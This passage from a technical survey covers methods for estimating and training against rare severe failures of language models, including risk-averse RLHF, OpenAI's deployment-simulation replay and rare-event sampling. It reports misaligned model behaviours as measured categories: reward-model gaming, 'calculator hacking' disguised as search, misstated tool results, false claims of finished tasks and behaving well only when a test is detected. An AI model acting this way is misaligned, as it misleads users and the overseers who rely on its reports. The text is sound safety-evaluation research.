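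Their main experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a fixed dataset in which people compared pairs of replies and labelled how harmful each was. A reply won if a judge model preferred it and a harm model rated it safer than the opponent's. The table gives win rates on the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts for models trained with the same algorithm.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety and helpfulness conflict | Most severe harms | Mild harms |
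|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, q = 25% | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| CVaR, q = 12.5% | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

Entropic risk did best in every column, but each figure depends on only 12 or 13 prompts and the error margins overlap. Training on the worst 12.5% gave no better results than training on the worst 25%, even though the test measured the worst 12.5%. This could be due to chance or to the smaller number of comparisons behind each update.

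Horwitz and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in average quality, measured by how often the judge preferred the replies, but tests of this size could have missed a small one. The safety win rate of the entropic and CVaR models was 1 to 3 points higher than with average training. Win rates are a poor measure of severity, though, because a slightly worse reply and a lethal one each count as one loss.

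### Which methods learn from logs alone

The three methods described so far all generate new replies during training and depend on a learned scorer. The game needs new replies even when the human comparisons are fixed, because the opponent's replies come from the current version of the model.

A developer can train from logs alone by multiplying each term of the CVaR gradient by its importance weight and using the recorded severity. This works when the assistant chooses among a few modes that were randomly assigned in the logs. When it generates whole texts, the weights become as unreliable as they were for evaluation, and training can again lower the CVaR estimate by making the logged replies less likely.

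Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also needs no new replies. It raises the probability of the preferred reply in each recorded pair relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Horwitz and colleagues show that their risk measures can replace the average in DPO too.

| Method | What it takes from the log | New replies | Learned scorer | Tail that it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
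| Weighted CVaR gradient | Contexts, actions, propensities, severities | No | No | Recorded severity |
| DPO with a tail measure | Pairs of replies and people's choices | No | No | Pairs that the model fits worst |
| Risk-Averse RLHF | Prompts | Yes | Yes | Reward-model scores, pooled over prompts |
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | Prompts | Yes | Yes | Reward-model scores within each prompt |
| Risk-sensitive preference games | Prompts and comparisons | Yes | Yes | Predicted losses to rival replies |

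Some of the pairs that a model fits worst are ones that a person labelled the wrong way round, so a poor fit doesn't necessarily mean that a pair is dangerous. DPO also can't teach the model to avoid a kind of failure that appears in none of the recorded replies.

### When the reward model is wrong in the tail

Selecting the replies with the worst scores also selects those the reward model has most wrongly marked down. In the earlier example, where the grader flagged 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms, 99% of the replies in the tail would be harmless. Training would mostly teach the language model to avoid whatever sets off false alarms, such as mentioning suicide in a supportive reply. It would not penalise failures that the reward model scores as harmless, because they never enter the tail.

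Training can also teach the model to score well without fixing the problem. Chaudhary and colleagues give an example in which a review reads "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting", and the risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved". The prompt scored −2.99 and the continuation +0.69. Training rewards this kind of gain, but the review now makes little sense.

The same effect could be dangerous with severe failures. Suppose a model gives harmful advice of severity 100 in one of every 1,000 replies, and training changes only the wording of that advice, so that the reward model no longer scores it as harmful. The measured CVaR at 1% falls from 10 to 0, while the true CVaR stays at 10.

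Risk-Averse RLHF used the same model's scores for training and evaluation, so its tests could not have detected this. Liu and colleagues did the same in their main tests, but also used another model, Gemma 4 31B, to rate the safety of Pythia-70M's replies. On the harm task at $q$ = 20%, the untuned model never beat the adjustable one, while a separate model trained at that $q$ beat the adjustable one 56% of the time. The improvement over the untuned model therefore doesn't depend on a single scorer. A second model can still miss the same problems as the first, and Liu and colleagues recommend checking with human ratings.

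### A few corrupted labels

People also make mistakes when they compare replies, and some may mislead the developer on purpose. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies what happens to CVaR when an adversary reverses some of the comparisons. Because CVaR divides an error in the estimated failure rate by $q$, a few false labels can change it a lot. If these labels hide a failure of severity 100 that occurs in 1 in 10,000 replies, the estimated average severity is 0.01 points too low, and the estimated CVaR at $q$ = 0.1% is 10 points too low.

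In Ni and Lai's setting, a system makes a choice in each of $K$ rounds, and a person then compares the result with a fixed reference. An adversary can reverse up to $C$ of these comparisons. If the effects of the choices are known, the total loss compared with always making the best choice is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{q}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,q},$$

leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ measures how clearly people's choices reflect differences in quality. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy comparisons, and the second is the cost of corruption. They are equal when $C = \sqrt{qK}$. With one million comparisons, that takes 1,000 false labels for the average ($q$ = 1) but only about 32 for CVaR at 0.1%. These are upper limits on the loss, so the actual damage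 may be smaller.

Their remedy gives less weight to comparisons with unfamiliar features, because a false label on such a comparison can move the estimate most. They tested it on a toy problem with nine choices and four outcomes, at $q$ = 20%. With 20 false labels in 6,000 rounds, its total loss was about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a method that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally. A method that ignored corruption sometimes lost even less, but with enough false labels its confidence limits no longer contained the truth.

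This remedy has a serious drawback for rare failures, because it would also give less weight to the first report of a new kind of failure, which is an unfamiliar comparison too. A developer with few such reports can usually have several people check each one instead. Ni and Lai's set-up rules this out because it allows only one comparison per round.

### Tail fractions far above real failure rates

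The smallest tail fraction in any of these training runs was 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% that a developer might use for rare severe failures. Most of the outputs these models learned to avoid were therefore fairly common.

The size of the runs also matters. GPT-2's film-review training produced about 25,000 replies. If the model had failed severely in 1 in 10,000 replies, the run would have contained two or three failures. Liu and colleagues' settings for the Pythia models produce 2.56 million replies, which would contain about 256 failures at the same rate. But those settings sample only 32 replies per prompt, so at $q$ = 0.1% a typical prompt would have no replies in its tail, and the threshold network would have to rely on other prompts.

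The theoretical guarantees also weaken quickly as $q$ shrinks. Liu and colleagues give an upper bound on how much worse the adjustable model can be at values of $q$ between those used in training. This bound grows in proportion to $1/q$, where $q$ is the smallest value in the range. Horwitz and colleagues' bound on the error from a fixed set of comparisons contains a factor of $1/q^2$, which is 16 at $q$ = 25% and one million at $q$ = 0.1%.

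Drawing risky prompts more often would put more severe failures in each batch. Suppose that all severe failures come from a known 1% of prompts and the developer takes half of each batch from that group. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in normal traffic then rises to 1 in 200 in the batch, or about two failures in every three batches of 128. Each reply from the group needs a weight of 0.02 to restore the normal mix of traffic. Oversampling does not help with failures on prompts that nobody knew were risky.

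The models and tasks are another reason for caution. The experiments included GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), and the largest model was Llama-3.1-8B (2024). The film-review and toxicity tasks involve continuing a short text, and Chaudhary and colleagues say they did not study question answering. An assistant that holds long conversations and uses tools can fail in many more ways, and a reward model that rates single replies may miss most of them.

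## Rerunning logged prompts and searching for rare failures

Weighting old replies rarely shows how often a new model or system prompt fails on ordinary traffic. Rerunning logged prompts avoids this problem because it generates new replies under the new setup. This measures fairly common failures reasonably well. For the rarest ones, the developer has to sample where failures are concentrated or extrapolate from prompts that nearly cause a failure.

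### What replay solves and what it leaves open

For each logged context $x_i$, the developer samples a new reply $y_i$ from the candidate $\pi$ and grades it. The estimate is then a plain average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(S(x_i, y_i)\big), \qquad y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i).$$

Rerunning logged prompts doesn't require weights, so the developer doesn't need propensities or token probabilities. In the earlier example, 999 out of 1,000 weighted logs contained no cases of the new model's new kind of dangerous advice. Rerunning one million prompts would produce about 200 cases.

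Replay still relies on a grader and on old prompts, which may differ from what users write to a new model. If the assistant uses tools, such as web search, someone has to supply the tools' results during replay.

Replay can also underestimate harm that builds up over several turns, because the candidate usually writes only one reply per conversation and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose a conversation has three turns, and severe harm follows only if the assistant endorses a user's delusion in all three. The old model does so in 1% of turns and the candidate in 10%, independently each time. In live use, the candidate would cause harm in 1 in 1,000 conversations. But the old model endorses the delusion in both of the first two turns in only 1 in 10,000 logged conversations, and the candidate adds the third endorsement in a tenth of those. Replay would therefore give an estimate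 of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times too low.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI calls its version of replay "deployment simulation". Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from logged ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader counted the known kinds. After the model's release, they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates with those from the simulation.

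The study used about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its 20 categories included harmful content, such as help with self-harm, and misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 was the strictest test. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The team made the final forecasts after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

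One experiment checked whether replay could predict which failures would become more or less common. It compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three model changes, the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7.

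Part of this gap comes from one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts. The test had found no unsafe replies in that category before or after the change, so it could not indicate a direction. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

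| Failure | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate under GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay predicted the large rise in misstated tool results almost exactly. But over all 20 categories, it was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change works well when rates are stable, but it cannot predict a new problem.

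The overall comparison is also weak evidence about rare failures, because the scoring method gave common ones much more weight. Fabricated facts alone counted against replay by more than the net difference between the two methods.

In a safety decision, forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low. The worst, which was 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

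### Where the forecast errors came from

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. If the simulated environment were perfect, this would reproduce the real failure rates, so any gap beyond chance comes from flaws in the environment. The effect of the prompts is the difference between GPT-5.4's failure rates when replayed on its own prompts and on prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic.

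The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users. They have since fixed this difference.

Developers can check for this kind of error before a release by rerunning the current model on prompts from its own logs. If the failure rates in the rerun differ from the logged ones, forecasts for the next model are likely to be wrong too.

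The small effect of the prompts is encouraging, but it was found in successive models with similar abilities. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the effect will stay small after a major change in a model's abilities. They also suggest replaying the most recent traffic.

Models are also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. They can often recognise handwritten tests, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer than it is. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests.

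### Replaying agents that use tools

Rerunning logged prompts is harder with an agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps, because its actions change things outside the conversation. An unreleased model that edits real files or sends real messages during a rerun could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI therefore has a second language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

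To measure realism, they had another model pick the real continuation of a session from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real sessions.

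The original session helps most when the candidate takes the same steps as the old model. If the candidate tries to delete a database that the old model never accessed, the imitating model has to predict the result without a record of it. Simulations may therefore be least reliable for new kinds of failure.

### Learning the environment from logs

A developer can also train a model of the environment, called a world model, on logged sessions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The candidate takes an action, the world model generates what the candidate would observe next, and the two alternate until the task ends. A separate component predicts the reward. Each observation is a list of numbers that summarises, for example, a web page. The world model generates each observation as a whole, instead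 of word by word, by starting from random noise and removing it in stages.

The researchers tested whether this method could rank agents that were absent from the training data. The tasks were answering questions, running simulated science experiments, doing household chores in a text game and shopping online. Over six comparisons, the average rank correlation with the agents' real performance was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Importance weighting averaged −0.61, so it tended to rank the agents backwards. The weight it gave a single session could reach about $10^{15}$.

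These rankings were fairly easy, however. Most comparisons were between five versions of one agent, which acted at random in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps. The results were also uncertain because there were only five versions. For one household-chore agent, the correlation was 0.67, with a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.

A method can rank agents correctly without estimating their failure rates correctly, and the researchers did not test failure-rate estimation. Small errors can also build up over a long task.

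The method could also hide failures because it steers each simulated observation towards situations in which the candidate would probably repeat the logged agent's later actions. In reality, the page that loads after a click doesn't depend on what the agent will click next. Steering improved the rankings, but it may lead simulations away from situations in which the candidate behaves differently from the logged agent, and those could include the candidate's worst failures.

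### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so OpenAI also tested replay on WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. For a given kind of failure, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

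In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the conversations are years older than the model.

The forecast errors for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds. This may be because WildChat contains few long tasks. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages.

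Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### Failures too rare for replay

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million replays. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

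The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher threshold. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would find any new kind with at least ten examples among about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for chance, the audit should then find new kinds that occur in at least 1 in 35,000 replies. The evidence for this assumption is weak, because the only new kind they knew of, calculator hacking, was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

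Replaying a log, however many times, will never reveal a failure if the log lacks the prompts that cause it. When the log contains those prompts but the model rarely fails on them, the developer can sample more efficiently.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling was first a way to design experiments. To estimate how often the candidate fails on a prompt $x$, the developer can draw replies from a different model $r$ that fails much more often, and then correct for the difference:

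$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{r(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim r(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $h(y)$ is 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the candidate fails in 1 in 10,000 replies. A set of 500 ordinary samples has a 95% chance of containing no failures. Now suppose $r$ makes every failing reply 2,000 times as likely, so that 20% of the replies drawn from $r$ fail. About 100 of 500 samples will be failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate is 100/2,000/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million samples to be as precise.

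The same formula applies to logs and to a sample designed to produce failures. In the designed sample, failures are common and each has a small weight. The logging policy wasn't chosen to produce the new model's failures, so the few that appear in logs can have very large weights.

The best possible $r$ writes only failing replies, in the same proportions as the candidate:

$$r^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,h(y)}{p(x)}.$$

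Every sample then has a weight of exactly $p(x)$, so a single sample would give the right answer. Building this model requires already knowing $p(x)$ and being able to recognise every failure in advance, but a rough approximation can still help.

A poor approximation can make the estimate misleading. If $r$ almost never produces a kind of failure that the candidate has, the estimate will usually omit it. One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the samples from the candidate itself and calculate the weights from the combined distribution, so that no weight can exceed 10.

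Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the approach on five open models, using 313 harmful requests. They first showed that a single reply per request is not enough to find rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

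Designed sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the reduction was greater for rarer failures. It could estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording can change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. The most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated failure rate from 1 in 5,000 to 45%, though this is an extreme case rather than a typical one. A developer who replays only the logged wording of a risky prompt could therefore miss failures that occur when another user words the same request differently.

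The method requires the model's weights, which the model's developer has. It still depends on a grader, and errors in token probabilities still accumulate over a long reply. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. The researchers chose prompts that were likely to provoke failures, because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible failure rate.

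### Checking an estimate of a rare failure

Estimates of very rare failures are hard to check because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, measuring the true rate by direct sampling takes too many samples. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 direct samples per request as their reference. If a request's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that those samples contain no failures. They excluded requests with no sampled failures, so the remaining reference rates for requests with this true rate are about 58% too high on average. One of their estimates was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling.

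Developers also need a fair way to compare methods that sometimes return an estimate of zero, because scores based on the logarithm of the estimate become infinite at zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. In the paper's tests on small models, methods that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalised more heavily. A developer who worries mainly about missing a severe failure might prefer such a method.

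### Copying promising unfinished replies

Weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from physics, draws every token from the original model and needs no failure-prone one. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt it to text:

1. Start many replies to the same prompt, with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Pause after a fixed number of tokens and group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in a failure.
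3. Give each group about the same number of places, copying replies in small groups and dropping some in large ones. Share each group's total weight equally among its places.
4. Continue writing, and repeat until the replies are complete.
5. Add up the weights of the replies that failed.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies look risky, and that 1% of risky beginnings end in a failure while the others never do. Ordinary sampling would produce 0.1 failures on average. If we instead sample 500 continuations from each group, about five of the risky ones fail. The risky group still has a total weight of 0.01, so each of its 500 replies has a weight of 0.00002, and the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. The fiftyfold increase in failures overstates the gain, because the 500 risky replies all continue from the same ten beginnings.

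The estimate is unbiased whatever the grouping, but a bad grouping makes it less precise. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text in about 1 in 80,000 replies. Grouping at random was less than a fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling, and grouping only by a toxicity score was 0.38 times as efficient. The best method in the main comparison grouped early text by the model's internal activity and later text by the toxicity score, and was 2.16 times as efficient. Even its estimates, from 14,336 samples, had a standard deviation larger than the rate of toxic replies.

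The samples also remain useful if the company later widens its definition of harm. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures nearly seven times as common. Estimates from the reused weighted ensemble samples were off by 1% to 14%. Two methods that had concentrated on the original failures gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the milder cases that now counted as failures.

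### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

The methods above estimate the risk of prompts that the developer already has. A forecast for a much larger deployment also has to allow for prompts riskier than any tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory for this, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

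They first estimate each prompt's failure probability $p$, the chance that one reply to it fails. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They convert each $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above $\psi$ follows a straight line, $a\psi + b$. Setting that share to $1/n$ gives

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}.$$

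The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Its slope $a$ is negative, so $k$ is positive and the worst prompt's failure probability rises with the number of prompts.

Suppose that a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows of the table below. The value of $-\log Q$ falls by a fifth, from 10 to 8, when the number of prompts rises tenfold. If it keeps falling at that rate, the forecast is:

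| Number of prompts | $-\log Q(n)$ | Failure probability of about the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 0.034% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.60% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares this forecasting to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down.

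Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had used for fitting. They used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

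Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled many replies to each prompt and searched for a keyword that indicated a harmful reply. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. Designed importance sampling could reduce the compute such measurements need. Angell and colleagues used it to predict the worst risk among 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%, although this extrapolates to only 2.3 times as many requests.

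The forecast is sensitive to a few prompts because the line depends on only ten points. In the example, if the measured probability for 1,000 prompts were 0.055% instead of 0.034%, the forecast for one million would be 4.2% instead of 1.7%.

It also fails if the worst prompts differ in kind from those in the test. If the model always fails on one type of prompt that makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of that type, and the other prompts give no sign of this failure. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so they did not study users who adapt to the model or start using it for new purposes.

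### Turning replays into an estimate of CVaR

A developer who wants to estimate CVaR can make better use of a limited number of replays through stratified sampling, dividing the prompts into groups and sampling some groups more heavily. Williams and colleagues mention this method only as future work.

Suppose a classifier sorts logged prompts into three groups before any replay, and the developer can run at most 100,000 replays. Each reply has a severity of 0, 10 or 100.

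| Group | Share of traffic | Replays | Severity 100 | Severity 10 | Conversations per million that each replay represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1% | 50,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Medium risk | 9% | 30,000 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Ordinary | 90% | 20,000 | 0 | 40 | 45 |

Each weight in the last column is the group's conversations per million divided by its replays. For the high-risk group, this is 10,000/50,000 = 0.2. Multiplying the counts by these weights gives 250 × 0.2 + 3 × 3 = 59 severe failures per million and 2,380 conversations with severity 10.

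At $q$ = 0.1%, the tail contains 1,000 conversations per million. The 59 severe failures come first, and conversations with severity 10 fill the other 941 places:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1\%} = \frac{59 \times 100 + 941 \times 10}{1{,}000} \approx 15.3.$$

The VaR is 10, and each extra severe failure per million replaces a conversation of severity 10, adding 0.09 points to CVaR. The estimated number of severe failures per million has a standard error of $\sqrt{250 \times 0.2^2 + 3 \times 3^2}$, or about 6, so the standard error of CVaR is about 0.55. If the developer had drawn all 100,000 prompts uniformly, the standard error of CVaR would have been about 2.2. Uniform sampling would need about 1.6 million replays to be as precise.

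But sampling known risks heavily leaves fewer replays for finding unknown ones. The 20,000 ordinary replays contained no severe failures, which by the rule of three is compatible with up to 135 per million conversations overall, more than twice the estimate. The next table compares three ways to divide the replays, assuming the same underlying failure rates.

| Replays: high, medium, ordinary | Standard error of CVaR | Points that undetected severe failures in ordinary conversations could add |
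|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 9,000, 90,000 (uniform) | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 50,000, 30,000, 20,000 | 0.55 | 12 |
| 20,000, 20,000, 60,000 | 0.73 | 4.1 |

The last option is a better compromise because it is nearly as precise about the known risks and leaves much less room for hidden ones.

False alarms matter most in the ordinary group. In the first design, a single harmless ordinary reply that the grader scores as 100 adds 45 severe failures per million to the estimated rate and about 4 points to CVaR. A person should therefore review every ordinary reply with a high score before the developer calculates the estimate.

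Designed importance sampling can be combined with these groups. If group $k$ has a share $W_k$ of the traffic and $n_k$ replays, and $v_i$ is the candidate's probability of reply $i$ divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, then the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_q = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{q}\sum_k \frac{W_k}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} v_i \max(s_i - z,\, 0) \right\}.$$

For ordinary replays, $v_i$ is 1. If the tenfold saving that Angell and colleagues found also held for the high-risk prompts, 5,000 designed samples could replace the 50,000 replays in the first design. Moving the other 45,000 replays to the ordinary group would cut the possible contribution of undetected failures from 12 points to about 3.7. The saving may be smaller in practice, because 1 in 200 high-risk replies fails severely, and designed sampling helps most when failures are rarer than that.
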